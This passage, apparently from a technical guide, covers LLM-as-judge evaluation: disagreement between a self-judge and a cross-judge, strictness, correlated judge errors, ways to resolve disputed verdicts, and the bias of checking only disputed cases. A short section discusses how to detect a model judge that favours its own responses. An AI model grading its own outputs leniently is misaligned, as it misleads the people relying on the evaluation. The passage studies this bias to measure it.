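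In the running example, the judges disagreed on 120 of 1,000 responses. If a second run changes 40 of the self-judge's verdicts and 60 of the cross-judge's, noise accounts for about 50 of the disputes, the average of the two numbers. The other 70 reflect a real difference between the judges. The calculation doesn't show which disputes are due to noise.

Re-running a judge on part of the data is enough for a rough estimate of how often it changes its verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) did this with a random 10% of the submissions in one of its experiments. The sample has to be random because a judge is more likely to change its verdict on disputed responses than on the rest.

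### When one judge is stricter

Judges can also disagree because one is stricter. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 14 models follow several instructions at once. In part of the benchmark, each of 1,471 tasks has a rubric, with an average of 6.8 items, and a response passes only if it satisfies every item. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B graded the same responses.

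A model's pass rate changed by 7.1 percentage points on average depending on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.97 between their rankings. A single judge's strictness therefore has little effect on its ranking of the models, but a large effect on the reported failure rates.

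The judges agreed on 94% to 96% of individual rubric items, with kappas of 0.53 to 0.64. A small difference in the judges' pass rates per item becomes larger when a response must pass every item. With 6.8 items per response, and if items fail independently, a judge that passes 95% of items passes $0.95^{6.8} \approx 71\%$ of responses, and a judge that passes 94% passes about 66%.

If one judge is stricter than the other, their disputes tend to split unevenly. In the running example, the cross-judge alone failed 90 responses and the self-judge alone failed 30. If the judges were equally strict, each dispute would be equally likely to go either way, and each side would nearly always have between 49 and 71 disputes. The actual split is far outside that range. This comparison is McNemar's test.

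The lopsided split is the same fact as the gap between the two failure rates, 18% and 24%, since

$$\frac{90 - 30}{1{,}000} = 6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The smaller group of disputes, the 30 responses that only the self-judge failed, shows something that the failure rates don't. If the judges ranked the responses identically and the cross-judge were simply stricter, it would fail every response that the self-judge failed, and this group would be empty. These 30 disputes must therefore have another cause. Noise could explain most of them, because 50 noisy disputes would put about 25 on each side if they split evenly. A group much larger than noise could produce would mean that the judges have different ideas of what counts as a failure.

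### Strictness or self-preference?

A self-judge that favours its own responses produces the same lopsided table as one that is lenient with everyone. To tell them apart, the evaluator has both models judge other models' responses to the same questions. The table below shows two possible outcomes for the running example.

| Responses judged | Candidate model fails | Second model fails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
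| The candidate's own | 18% | 24% | 6 points |
| Other models', if the judges differ only in strictness | 19% | 25% | 6 points |
| Other models', if the candidate favours only itself | 25% | 25% | 0 points |

The result can also fall in between. If the gap on other models' responses is 2 points, general strictness explains 2 of the original 6 points, and the other 4 are specific to the candidate's responses.

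The comparison works best if the other models fail about as often as the candidate. A lenient judge that misses 30% of failures understates the failure rate by 6 percentage points when 20% of responses are bad, but by 12 when 40% are. The other models should also be unrelated to both judges, since a judge may favour responses from related models as well as its own.

The extra 4 points may arise because the candidate favours its own writing, because it accepts the same mistakes it made when answering, or because the second model is unusually harsh on this candidate. Unusual harshness becomes less likely if a third judge fails about as many of the candidate's responses as the second model does, relative to other models' responses.

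Claude Opus 4.6 was both a judge and a candidate in Xu and colleagues' experiment. A generous score for its own responses would be weak evidence of self-preference, because the model scored nearly every candidate generously.

### What agreement can hide

In pass-or-fail grading, if each response has a single correct verdict, exactly one judge is wrong in every dispute. The 120 disputes in the running example therefore contain 120 wrong verdicts, and the judges' average error rate is at least 6%. The table doesn't give a useful upper limit on that rate, because both judges may be wrong on the same responses. Kappa doesn't give one either, since it counts shared mistakes as agreement.

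The missing piece of information is how far the judges' errors overlap. The usual measure is the phi coefficient, written $\varphi$, which is the correlation between one judge's errors and the other's. If each judge is wrong on a share $e$ of the responses, and both are wrong on a share $b$, then

$$\varphi = \frac{b - e^2}{e(1-e)}.$$

$\varphi$ is 0 when the judges' errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. The next table uses 1,000 responses, with each judge wrong on exactly 100.

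| Error correlation | Both judges wrong | Disputed responses | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 | 1.2% |
| 0.39 | 45 | 110 | 5.1% |
| 0.60 | 64 | 72 | 6.9% |

Both judges are 90% accurate in every row. As their errors overlap more, they agree more often and their agreement becomes less reliable. A low number of disputes can therefore mean that the judges are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

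*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight judges from the Qwen3 and MiniMax families, treats error correlation as a part of judge reliability separate from accuracy. Calculating it requires reference labels, and few projects have as many as *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of riddles in 51 languages. Native speakers labelled 59% of the 170,520 model responses. Simple rules and two judge models that the researchers had validated against human judgments scored most of the rest.

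### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of judges provides. The nine judges, from seven model families, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their main task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, 100 people had already given their answer, and the most common answer served as the reference label. These people had disagreed little on a third of the pairs, moderately on another third and a lot on the rest.

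Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, with a range from 0.161 to 0.603. Kohli converts the average into an effective number of votes with a formula from survey statistics:

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges. The idea is that averaging $k$ independent votes divides their random variance by $k$. When the errors are correlated, the variance falls only by a factor of $n$. For the nine judges,

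$$n = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

With the same average correlation, two judges provide

$$n = \frac{2}{1 + 0.391} \approx 1.44$$

effective votes. The second judge adds less than half a vote. For the least correlated pair in the panel the total would be 1.72, and for the most correlated pair 1.25. Adding more judges of the same kind has little effect, because $n$ can never exceed $1/\varphi$, which is about 2.6 here.

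Picking judges from different companies barely helped. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.437.

Kohli repeated the experiment on two more inference datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. The majority vote beat the best single judge only on the first dataset, and by a negligible margin.

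| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

An evaluator without reference labels wouldn't know which judge was best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice. Picking the best of nine after seeing the results also slightly overstates how good that judge is.

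Some of the correlation could mean that certain items are hard for everyone. Kohli simulated judges that made the same kinds of error at each of three levels of difficulty, but made them independently. Their majority vote was right about 94% of the time on the first dataset, compared with 72.0% for the real panel. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap. However, the simulation measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and an item can be easy for people but hard for every model.

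The reference labels could also cause some of the correlation. If the most common human answer is wrong, all the judges that give the right answer are marked wrong on the same item. This can't be the main explanation, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed. The number of effective votes was even lower on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

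The result also held when the prompt and temperature were changed. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94, so reasoning seems to have made them share the same errors more often.

All four tasks ask the judge to choose from a few fixed options, and three of them are about language inference. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier. The exact figure of 0.39 may therefore not apply to current models grading long responses against a rubric.

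### What a unanimous verdict is worth

On Kohli's first dataset, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. On the other 681 items, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were therefore more likely to be correct, but their 9.1% error rate was far above the roughly 0.02% expected from nine independent judges.

Pass-or-fail grading could hide more of the errors that judges share. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but they gave the same wrong answer on only 29. The other 22 showed up as disagreements because the task had two possible wrong answers. Pass-or-fail grading has only one wrong verdict per item, so judges that are all wrong always agree. Two judges are also more likely to agree than nine, and their agreement is usually weaker evidence.

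In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) got better results from unanimous verdicts. They used seven models with three prompts each, making 21 judges, to check whether the descriptions of 12,726 products supported claims such as "colour: silver". The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, about the same as in Kohli's panel, so the 21 judges amounted to 2.6 effective votes. Yet the majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

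The reference labels in that comparison are biased towards the panel. A program had generated the products along with their labels, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted a label without review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 89% of the products. A single judge that correctly disagreed with the majority on one of these products would be marked wrong. An expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels overturned only 3%, so the bias is probably too small to explain the panel's whole three-point lead. The effective number of votes evidently doesn't determine whether a panel beats its best member.

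The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous verdicts in that check and 12 of the 300 others. Even with no errors in 100, the true error rate could be as high as about 3.6%. The unanimous verdicts also had extra support, because the program's label agreed with them. The task probably matters as well, since a product description often settles whether the item is silver, whereas Kohli had deliberately included sentence pairs that people interpret differently.

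Among the 21 judges, adding a second model also helped more than adding a second prompt. Errors correlated at 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and at 0.34 between different models. By the formula, two prompts for one model provide 1.31 effective votes, and two different models provide 1.49. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, and one model with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time.

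### Confident errors that judges share

The study closest to rubric grading with current models is by Rao and Callison-Burch. They compared three ordinary judge models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models" (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider), which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. All five graded the same 5,003 pairs of a submission and a rubric criterion, taken from seven benchmarks with human labels.

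These judges mostly made the same mistakes, even though they work very differently. Where Jev was most confident but wrong, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated these errors too. So even when two judges agree and one is very confident, an evaluator can't assume the verdict is correct.

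The overlap was clearest on criteria with several levels, such as ratings of essays written by language learners. On all seven datasets with such ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. With Jev as the decision model, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people on the learner essays.

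Some of these shared "errors" may come from a different reading of the rubric. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three ordinary judges gave lower ratings on average than the people did. The human raters had each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges had rubrics written by the researchers, so the raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics left out.

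## Who should decide the disputed cases?

The resolver must determine which of the two disagreeing judges is right. It can be a fixed rule, a third model, a stronger model, a discussion between the judges, or a person. The table compares these options for the 120 disputes in the running example.

| Resolver | What it sees | Cost of 120 disputes | Errors it can inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, such as "any fail counts as a fail" | Only the two verdicts | Nothing | Those of whichever judge the rule follows |
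| Third model of similar ability | Question, response, criteria, any reference answer | 120 cheap calls | Mistakes it shares with the judge that is wrong |
| Stronger model | The same | 120 expensive calls | Shared mistakes, and faults in the criteria or scale |
| Discussion between the judges | Each other's verdicts and reasons | 480 calls for two rounds | Those of the more persuasive judge |
| Person | The same as a third model, ideally | About 10 hours at five minutes each | The judges' errors, if the person sees and trusts their verdicts |

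None of these can repair an error that both judges make, because that case never reaches the resolver.

### The resolver's competition

A resolver is only worth having if it beats the simple rule of always following the better judge. Results in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) show how hard that can be. The paper compares Jev, the decision model that Rao and Callison-Burch also tested, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions with objectively correct answers. Jev made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 24, and both were wrong on 15 of the pairs.

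The two judges disagreed on 69 pairs, and GPT-6 was right on 60 of them, or 87%. A third model that was right on 80% of the disputes would have made about 14 errors, compared with 9 from following GPT-6. Even resolving every dispute correctly would have raised accuracy only from GPT-6's 93.1% to 95.7%.

These figures depend on the benchmark's labels, so a member of the research team also ruled on the disputes without seeing the labels or either judge's output. The rulings favoured GPT-6 on 57 of the 69 pairs and Jev on one, with 11 undecided. A third opinion is more useful when neither judge is clearly better, as on RewardBench, which has easier comparisons and where the two judges were about equally accurate by the benchmark's labels. There the rulings favoured GPT-6 on 17 of 29 disputes and Jev on 5, with 7 undecided.

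An evaluator who always follows the cross-judge in disputed cases doesn't need the self-judging pass for the final count, since the cross-judge's verdict also stands wherever the two judges agree. The self-judging pass would then be useful only for studying the self-judge.

A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it resolves disputes, because disputed cases are usually harder than average. Suppose a third model is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 responses in the running example, and 40 of those errors fall among the 120 disputes. It is 90% accurate overall but only 67% accurate on the disputes.

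### Fixed rules

With two judges, the evaluator can count a response as a failure if either judge fails it, or only if both do. In the running example, the first rule gives a failure rate of 27% and the second gives 15%. With three judges, the evaluator can also use a majority vote.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared such rules on 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems. Three inexpensive models (GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B) graded each proof against a reference solution. Experts had also graded the proofs from 0 to 7. A grade of 6 or 7 from the experts counted as a pass, and 65.9% of the proofs failed. The rates below follow from the precision and recall Grayzel reports.

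| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Reported failure rate | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fail counts as a fail | 93.2% | 22.3% | 69.0% | 121 |
| Majority of three | 83.8% | 8.8% | 58.2% | 137 |

The strict rule's slight lead in accuracy over the majority vote is within the margin of error. Grayzel predicted that the strict rule would be more accurate on 600 proofs set aside from the earlier analysis, but the two tied at 87.3%. On a second benchmark, the majority vote did a little better. In every test, though, the strict rule accepted fewer bad proofs and rejected more good ones, so the choice between the rules should depend on which error is worse for the evaluator's purpose.

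A strict rule also rejects every good proof that its strictest judge rejects. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejected 39% of the good proofs on the second benchmark, and the strict rule rejected 41%. Adding a lenient judge doesn't help, because it can't overturn another judge's fail. Across the original 1,000 proofs, adding Gemma to the other two judges changed only one verdict under this rule.

### A third model as tie-breaker

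In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) call a third judge only when the first two disagree. Five models each answered 300 questions from each of five datasets, giving 7,500 short responses. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B graded them against reference answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo broke the ties.

In pass-or-fail grading, a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree, so calling the third judge only on disputes gives the same verdicts as a full three-way vote, provided each judge's verdicts don't change between runs. Badshah and Sajjad compared the two methods on 16 combinations of candidate model and dataset. The scores differed by at most 0.1 points on 11 of them, but on one the full vote was 6.8 points better. They attribute such gaps to cases where both the first judges and the tie-breaker were wrong, but those cases would hurt both methods equally, so some of the underlying verdicts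 must have differed between the two tests.

The judges disagreed on 1,318 of the 7,500 responses, so the method saved 82% of the tie-breaker's calls and just over a quarter of all judging calls. The saving depended on the share of disputed responses, which ranged from 4.7% to 44.3%. That share was highest on FreshQA, a dataset that includes questions about recent events, where the judges often accepted outdated answers. The paper's summary puts the reduction in tie-breaker calls at 82–94%, which is too high for FreshQA.

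Badshah and Sajjad measured accuracy by comparing the final verdicts with the majority verdict of three graduate students. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and for fails. It ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 over 21 combinations of candidate and dataset, and in every combination the method beat all five models they tested as single judges. On one dataset, GPT-4o, a stronger single judge, scored 0.784, while the three weaker judges together scored 0.887.

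Reference answers made grading much easier. Llama's macro-F1 fell from 0.977 to 0.566 when it graded GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to one set of questions without references. A tie-breaker without a reference might do little better than guess, so these results don't carry over to essays or advice.

The tie-breaker, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was also one of the five candidates, so it judged its own responses in 257 of the disputes. When a DeepSeek model broke the ties instead, macro-F1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses rose from 0.887 to 0.912 on one dataset and fell from 0.984 to 0.963 on another. With 300 responses per dataset, neither change is good evidence for or against favouritism. An evaluator should still choose a tie-breaker unrelated to the candidate and, ideally, to the cross-judge.

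### A stronger model

Expensive models become affordable when they grade only the disputed cases. In Grayzel's study, grading one proof cost about $0.16 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $0.0016 with GPT-OSS-120B. At those prices, using Opus for the 120 disputes in the running example would cost about $19, compared with $162 for all 1,000 responses.

However, a stronger model doesn't always resolve a dispute. Under the strict rule, the three inexpensive judges disagreed with the human grader on 121 proofs. Grayzel had GPT-5.5, which is stronger than all three, regrade 40 of them without seeing the human grade or the judges' scores. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the judges on 18. The sample overrepresented proofs that the judges had passed and the human had failed. After correcting for that, GPT-5.5 would be expected to agree with the human about 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

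GPT-5.5 usually accepted the broad argument of the proof and based its verdict on one technical question, such as whether a student may cite a well-known theorem without proving it. That question is about the grading standard, so more mathematical ability doesn't answer it. The scale also caused trouble, because the prompt allowed only scores of 0, 1, 6 and 7. A judge that considered a proof mostly right had to choose between a clear fail and a pass. Of the 45 proofs that the judges passed and the human failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. GPT-5.5 had the same problem because it used the same prompt.

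Most of the disputes between Jev and GPT-6 on JudgeBench, by contrast, had a right answer that the stronger judge could work out. On the maths, coding and reasoning pairs, the blind rulings favoured GPT-6 by 43 to 0. Li and colleagues found that Jev nearly matched GPT-6 when the verdict was evident from the text, but fell 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, maths, code and logic. A stronger resolver is therefore worth using when the weaker judges have missed a fact or a step, but clearer criteria will probably help more when they disagree about the standard.

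### What the resolver should see

A resolver that sees the earlier verdicts may defer to them. As Li and colleagues point out, showing a second judge the first one's verdict gives it more information but makes its errors depend on the first judge's. In their system, the second judge sees only the original material.

When two judges disagree on whether a response passes or fails, the resolver loses no information if their verdicts are hidden, because knowing that one unnamed judge passed the response and another failed it shows only that the case is disputed. The verdicts become informative when the resolver knows which judge gave each one, but that knowledge is also the most likely to bias it.

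In 90 of the 120 disputes in the running example, the self-judge passed a response that the cross-judge failed. A resolver that was shown which judge gave each verdict, and expected self-judges to be lenient, might fail most of the 90. The evaluator would then conclude that the self-judge had been too generous, which the resolver had assumed from the start. Labels can also bias judgments in the opposite direction. In experiments by Chae and colleagues, judges marked down work labelled as another model's.

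Even a resolver that sees no verdicts can guess that every case it receives is contested, and it may then look harder for faults. To counter this, the evaluator can mix in some agreed cases without identifying them. The person who ruled on the disputes between Jev and GPT-6 also received 20 control items.

Hiding the judges' reasons is harder to justify, because the resolver might miss evidence without them. Hamdi and colleagues showed the resolver these reasons in their study of failed coding runs. The judges were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and the resolver was GPT-6 Astra. A run counted as disputed if the judges differed on any of several labels, which partly explains why 58% of the runs needed a ruling.

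Unlike a vote, GPT-6 could also assign labels that none of the three judges had given. This is useful when a case involves a long record and several possible labels. However, GPT-6 came from the same developer as one of the judges and as the agents behind 94 of the runs, and an argument keeps its style even when the names are hidden. Hamdi and colleagues caution that the final labels may still contain mistakes.

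An evaluator who wants the resolver to decide independently but also consider the judges' reasons can ask it for two rulings. The resolver first rules from the original material alone, then sees the anonymous reasons and may revise its ruling. Recording both rulings shows how often the reasons changed the ruling, and a person can check whether the changes were improvements.

### Discussion and debate

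The two judges could also discuss the case until they agree. This gives each of them a chance to notice something it missed, but they may agree only because one gives in. Groups of models can also hold on to mistakes, as the copies of GPT-4o mini often did in Arman's experiment. In a discussion, each judge learns what the other decided, so the evaluator loses the second independent opinion.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts and a separate judge decides. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly with a debate and 48% without one. Human judges answered 88% correctly with a debate and 60% without.

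Much of that benefit may come from the debaters knowing things the judge doesn't. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found that debate helped when only the debaters could read the source text. When the judge had the same information, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

In most disputed cases, the resolver can read the same question, response and reference answer as the judges. Debate is more promising when the material is too long for the resolver to study in full, such as a record of several hours of work by a coding agent. The debaters can direct the resolver to the relevant passages, and the resolver can check their quotations. For a short response, a ruling without debate takes less work, and there is no good evidence that it would be worse.

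### Escalation by confidence

An evaluator can get a second opinion whenever the first judge's confidence is low, without waiting for a dispute. In Li and colleagues' system, the first judge is Jev, and its confidence is the highest probability it gives to any verdict. If that confidence reaches a threshold, Jev's verdict stands. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the case and its verdict is final.

With a threshold of 0.9, Jev passed 31% of cases on to GPT-6 in a test on 1,610 pairs of answers not used to choose the threshold. The combined system was right on 93.4% of all the pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. It beat GPT-6 because the two judges made different mistakes and most of Jev's mistakes were among its less confident verdicts. The saving was smaller on the harder JudgeBench pairs, where Jev passed on 65% of cases and the system cost two thirds as much as GPT-6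 alone.

To choose the threshold, the evaluator needs a set of $n$ labelled cases that both judges have graded. For each case, let $d$ be 1 if the combined system is right and the stronger judge is wrong, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 otherwise. If $\bar{d}$ is the average and $s$ the standard deviation, Li and colleagues recommend the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\bar{d} - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \geq -0.02.$$

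The left side is a cautious estimate of how much accuracy the system gains or loses, and the rule tolerates a loss of two percentage points. With 100 cases the rule is very strict. If the system wins one case and loses another, $\bar{d}$ is 0 but $s$ is about 0.14, so the left side is −0.023, which is below the −0.02 limit. In simulations with about 100 labels, the risk of losing more than two points was about 5% with the rule and about 45% with the plain average.

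The labelled cases have to resemble the ones that the system will judge. In one test, Li and colleagues used the plain average to choose a threshold for another stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 32 of the 96 pairs they used to choose it came from JudgeBench, and the system gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. They later applied the cautious rule to two new sets of difficult questions, choosing a separate threshold for each. The system matched GPT-6's accuracy on 570 pairs, but it had to pass 74% of them to the stronger judge and saved only a quarter of the cost.

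*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) presents a method with a formal guarantee of agreement with people. The evaluator chooses a target level of agreement, such as 95%, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 5%. The method then uses cases with human labels to set a confidence threshold for each judge in a chain of models, ordered from cheapest to most expensive. A case moves up the chain until a judge's confidence meets its threshold. If none does, the system gives no verdict.

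A simple calculation shows how labelled cases can support such a guarantee. Suppose a judge agrees with people on all 59 randomly chosen cases above some threshold. If its true rate of agreement were only 95%, it would match them 59 times in a row with probability

$$0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%.$$

The evaluator can therefore claim at least 95% agreement with a risk of error below 5%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one would raise that risk. One solution is to start with the strictest threshold, lower it step by step, and stop at the first one that fails the test.

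The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the new ones are random draws from the same population. It may not hold if the candidate model or the type of question changes, or if the evaluator sets the threshold on ordinary responses and then uses it for disputes, which are harder. It also covers only the average agreement with people over all accepted cases, so agreement can be much lower on one type of question.

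Escalating cases by confidence also fails if the judge is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. On general responses without reference text, Jev agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 0.91 and was no higher when it was right. No confidence threshold could have separated its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones. In a two-pass evaluation, escalating by confidence can reduce the number of cases sent to the second judge, but it will miss some of the confident errors that a full second pass would reveal.

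### Human rulings

People usually decide the cases that models can't settle. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, had six models judge 624 pairs of a claim and its cited source. For each pair, the models decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. They were unanimous on 870 of the 1,248 decisions, and a human reviewer settled the other 378.

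On the split decisions about relevance, the individual models matched the human ruling in 38% to 85% of cases. On factual support, they matched it in 43% to 67%. Random guessing would match about half of such yes-or-no rulings, so the weakest models would have resolved the disputes worse than chance. The best model would have done fairly well on relevance, but nobody could have identified it without the human rulings. On factual support, even the best model would have been wrong about a third of the time.

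These figures may make the models look better than they are, because the reviewer examined their decisions and the paper doesn't describe any blinding. In 44% of the split decisions, only one model had dissented, and a reviewer who saw five votes against one could easily have followed the majority.

The criteria probably caused many of the disputes. Models often disagreed about sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim. Under the relevance prompt, models had to judge whether the source provided "supporting information", which overlaps with the separate criterion of factual support. Rewording that prompt might have prevented a good part of the 263 relevance disputes that went to the reviewer.

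People are most reliable when the task is clear. The three students in Badshah and Sajjad's study had reference answers and could look things up online, and they agreed on at least 96% of responses for 23 of the 25 combinations of candidate and dataset. But even a careful expert can't always decide, as the 11 undecided pairs from JudgeBench show. The evaluator should let a human resolver record "undecided", because a forced choice would hide cases that have no single right verdict.

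If a person doesn't have time to rule on every dispute, their rulings on a random sample can show whether a model is good enough to do it. Suppose the person rules blindly on 40 of the 120 disputes and a model resolver gives the same verdict on 36. The model's true rate of agreement with that person on the disputes is then probably between 76% and 97%. The same 40 rulings show how often the cross-judge was right. If the cross-judge also matches about 36 of them, the model resolver adds nothing, and the evaluator can follow the cross-judge.

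## What goes wrong if only disputed cases are checked?

If a resolver rules only on the disputed cases, any error that both judges make goes uncorrected into the final count. Medical researchers argued over the same shortcut in the 1990s, when laboratories compared a new test with an old one and ran a third test only where the two disagreed.

### The true labels of the running example

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 responses truly fail and 800 truly pass.

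| Verdicts | Truly failing | Truly passing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges fail | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| Only the self-judge fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Only the cross-judge fails | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Both judges pass | 30 | 700 | 730 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The self-judge was too lenient and the cross-judge was too strict, which the first table of verdicts did not show. The self-judge misses 60 of the 200 failures and the cross-judge misses 40, but the cross-judge also fails 80 good responses, twice as many as the self-judge.

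A perfect resolver would find that 40 of the 120 disputed responses truly fail. Added to the 150 agreed failures, they give a final count of 190, or 19%, against a true 20%. That looks like a good result, but 50 of the 880 agreed verdicts are wrong and nobody has looked at them. The total is nearly right only because the errors partly cancel:

$$200 - 30 + 20 = 190.$$

If the judges had made no false alarms in common, the same perfect resolver would have produced a count of 170.

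The damage is worse when the evaluator uses the resolved labels to grade the judges. The 30 failures that both judges missed are now labeled "pass", so they don't count as misses for either judge. The 20 good responses that both judges failed are labeled "fail" and count as successful detections. The self-judge therefore seems to catch 160 of 190 failures, when it actually catches 140 of 200.

| | Against the resolved labels | Against the true labels |
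|---|---|---|
| Self-judge's detection rate | 84% | 70% |
| Cross-judge's detection rate | 95% | 80% |
| Self-judge's false-alarm rate | 2.5% | 5% |
| Cross-judge's false-alarm rate | 7.4% | 10% |

Checking only the disputed cases still gives the correct difference between the two judges' error counts, because shared errors add equally to both. The self-judge is right in 70 of the disputes and the cross-judge in 50, so the cross-judge makes 20 more errors overall. But the resolved labels give error counts of 50 and 70, while the true counts are 100 and 120.

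### Discrepant analysis

Laboratories had a good reason to run a third test when evaluating new tests for chlamydia, a common sexually transmitted infection. The established method, growing the bacterium in a cell culture, almost never detects an infection that isn't there, but it misses some real ones. When researchers compared newer, more sensitive tests with culture, many of the new tests' apparent false alarms were infections that culture had missed. So they ran a third test on the specimens where the first two disagreed, corrected those results, and assumed that the agreed results were right. This became known as discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. In *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (1998), Alonzo and Pepe trace its use back to at least 1984.

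Alonzo and Pepe work through a study by Wu and colleagues of 324 people at two clinics in China and Taiwan. The study evaluated an immunoassay, which uses antibodies to detect the bacterium. The immunoassay agreed with culture on 20 positive and 294 negative specimens. Seven specimens were positive only on the immunoassay and three only in culture.

With culture as the reference, the immunoassay detected 20 of 23 infections, or 87%. The third test, which looks for the bacterium's DNA, confirmed four of the seven immunoassay-only positives and rejected one of the three culture-only positives. These corrections raised the immunoassay's detection rate to 24 of 26 infections, or 92%.

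The DNA test had also found two infections among the 294 agreed negatives. With those included, the immunoassay detected 24 of 28 infections, or 86%, slightly below the researchers' original figure. Errors in fewer than 1% of the agreed negatives cancelled the whole improvement. Using a slightly different definition of infection, Alonzo and Pepe calculate that nine such errors would have lowered the detection rate to 67%.

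### Hadgu's objection and the defence

Hadgu (1996) published the first objection, in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*. He argued that the method overestimates the accuracy of the new test even when the third test is perfect. The running example shows the same bias with a perfect resolver.

Green, Black and Johnson (1998) partly defended discrepant analysis in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*. They compared it with treating culture as the truth, as researchers would otherwise have done. Under conditions typical of chlamydia testing, discrepant analysis gave specificity estimates with only a small bias, generally smaller than the bias from using culture alone.

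Green and colleagues judged the sensitivity estimate less favourably, as it depends critically on whether culture's specificity is exactly 100% or slightly lower. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are infected and culture wrongly reports an infection in 1% of the other 950, or about ten people. In the version they studied, the third test covers only specimens that are positive on the new test and negative in culture, so it never corrects those ten errors. If the new test correctly returns a negative result for all ten, it appears to have missed ten infections. This lowers its measured sensitivity, while infections missed by both tests raise it, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

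Hadgu replied in *Discrepant Analysis* (1999) that the overestimates of both sensitivity and specificity can be large enough to matter clinically. His more basic objection was that a new test should never help determine the true status it will be measured against. This objection holds even where the bias is small. In the running example, 880 of the 1,000 resolved labels are the verdicts of the judge under evaluation.

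Alonzo and Pepe proposed a composite reference that combines the other tests and excludes the new one. A chlamydia specimen would count as infected if either culture or the DNA test was positive. By this reference, the immunoassay's detection rate on the data from Wu and colleagues was 83%.

The composite suits culture because culture rarely gives a false positive, but it would work badly for the judges in the running example. To evaluate the self-judge, the resolver would have to check all 760 responses that the cross-judge passed, and the cross-judge's 80 false alarms would all count as failures. The reference would contain 280 failures, of which the self-judge flagged 160, so its detection rate would appear to be 57% instead of 70%.

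### Which way the error goes

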